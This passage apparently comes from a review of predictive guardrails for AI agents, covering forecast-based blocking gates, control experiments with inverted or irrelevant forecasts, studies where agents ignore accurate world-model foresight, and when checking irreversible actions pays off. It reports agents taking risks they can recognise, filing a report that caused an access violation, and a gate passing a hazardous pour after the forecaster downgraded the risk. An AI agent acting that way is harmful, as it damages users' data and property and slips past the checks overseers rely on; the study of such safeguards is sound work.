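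The researchers compared direct forecasts, which judge only the distant step, with iterative ones, which first predict each step in between. Neither was consistently better. With the full policies, Qwen3.5-27B had higher accuracy, precision and recall on the proposed office action when it forecast directly. At the sixth step, the iterative forecasts were more accurate overall but had lower recall, so someone choosing a method by accuracy would pick the one that misses more risks. Rollouts also predict the steps in between, so this result gives no reason to expect them to find more harms than a direct question.

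These results still do not measure recall for tail harms. The correct answers come from one recorded run, so a justified warning about a one-in-a-thousand loss would nearly always score as a false alarm. The test also counts policy violations, which may not have severe consequences.

### Wrong forecasts with high safety scores

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of forecasts by altering the forecasts in the blocking mode. One version replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a statement that the workspace contains several folders. Another inverted the forecast, so the gate and the agent treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. A third replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox.

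| Feedback on office tasks | Qwen: safety, completion | GLM: safety, completion | Gemini: safety, completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1, 82.4 | 74.5, 77.3 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1, 13.7 | 87.4, 19.8 | 100.0, 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7, 78.3 | 73.8, 78.6 | 82.4, 89.7 |

The forecasts that were deliberately inverted to be wrong produced the highest safety scores. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that uses inverted forecasts presumably blocks nearly everything, including the steps an agent must complete before it can do harm. Gemini got a perfect safety score but completed almost nothing.

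When irrelevant text replaced the real explanations, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell to 71.9. This version also removed the numerical score, the policy information and the suggested actions, but it kept the forecaster's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the forecasts could still affect safety through the gate. The result shows that Qwen could score well on safety without meaningful feedback, and suggests that such feedback helps an agent find another way to finish its work. Irrelevant text also raised GLM's safety score, but it lowered Gemini's on both measures, so Gemini seems to have made some use of the original feedback.

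### Warnings at random as a control

A test of a guardrail needs a control whose warnings don't depend on forecasts of harm. Suppose a guardrail blocks 10% of an agent's actions and raises its safety score from 77 to 85. A control could block a random 10% of actions and give the agent the same number of chances to revise. If the score with this control reaches 82, the forecasts account for only three of the eight points. A second control could warn about every action to show how high the score can go through obstruction alone.

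The same problem affects tests of the prompts and sampling methods that produce warnings. An agent that behaves more cautiously after reading a pre-mortem of its plan may be responding to a real danger on the list or just to the list's alarming tone. To test this, a researcher could also give each agent a list written for a different plan, which would keep the number and tone of the warnings but remove their connection to the task. The researcher could conclude that the content mattered only if agents made better decisions with their own lists than with the swapped ones.

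Results also have to include task completion, preferably as the share of tasks completed safely. SafePred did well on that measure, so obstructing tasks can't explain its gains. A random control would still help show how much of the gain came from prediction, because pausing to revise an action could improve it regardless of the forecast.

### Accurate futures that agents do not use

Better forecasts may not be enough to make decisions safer, because agents often use accurate forecasts poorly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models access to an exact copy of their environment, where they could try out an action before taking it. The tasks were navigation, robot manipulation and two puzzle games. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for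 GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

Some agents rarely used the copy, such as GPT-4o, which tried it in 18% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task. Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in planning loops, misread the results, or simulated only the action they already favoured and took the result as confirmation.

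*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in agents built on three Qwen models. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and a judge picked one. In some runs, the judge also saw real screenshots of what would follow each action, up to three steps ahead. When the agent and the judge had a tutorial for the task, the screenshots made no significant difference. With Qwen3-VL-32B and a limit of 50 steps, for example, the success rate on everyday computer tasks was 57.4% without the screenshots and 57.5–58.0% with them. Without a tutorial, seeing two steps ahead raised the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

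In the failed runs, the most common problem was that the agent couldn't tell whether it had finished the task. The second most common was that the judge couldn't work out from the screenshots which action made progress, and it often repeated an action that had already failed. A language model sorted these failures into categories, so the exact counts are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues used judges with no training in comparing futures. A trained judge might do better, as Vanguard did with summaries of the real continuation.

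Both studies measured task success. Avoiding harm could be easier, because a judge only has to recognise a disaster, not find the best route. But Tang and colleagues had already found that agents take risks they can identify when asked, and Zhao and colleagues' records contain similar lapses. In one office task, an agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast, which showed no risk. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, and the evaluator recorded an access violation.

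In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecaster recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, and the forecaster noted the same hazard, but this time it called the hazard "manageable" and rated the risk at 0.45. This was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the safety check failed.

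### Harms that justify the delay

The case for predictive guardrails is strongest for actions that people can't undo. Chen and colleagues argue that the most severe failures in practice often start with decisions that look harmless but make irreversible changes. For example, a reactive guardrail that detects missing backups once the archives are gone is too late. The results for blocking are also somewhat encouraging. Blocking raised safety scores in the office tasks for every model, with little or no loss of completed work for Qwen and Gemini. Gemini's safety score rose by another 10 points when sandbox results replaced the forecasts, so at least one agent benefited from better information.

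Checking every action would waste much of this benefit. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the tokens per task and tripled the average running time. In a separate test on recorded WASP steps, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If these errors were independent, an agent taking 15 safe actions would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Reading a log file doesn't justify the extra tokens, delay and false alarms, but deleting data, sending money or publishing a document might. As in the earlier base-rate calculation, whether to check an action depends on how bad a missed harm would be compared with the burden of a check.

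For tail harms, the gate also needs a different rule. A threshold on the probability of harm will allow the backup deletion, because the records survive 999 times in 1,000. The gate should instead compare the expected loss with the gain, which are 5 units and 1 unit in the running example. It can also do better than refusing the deletion by holding it until someone restores the newest backup on a test machine. Suppose this test reduces the gain by half a unit. If it reliably detects incomplete backups and these are uncommon, the company gains about half a unit on average, compared with nothing if the gate refuses every deletion and a loss of 4 units if it allows every deletion.
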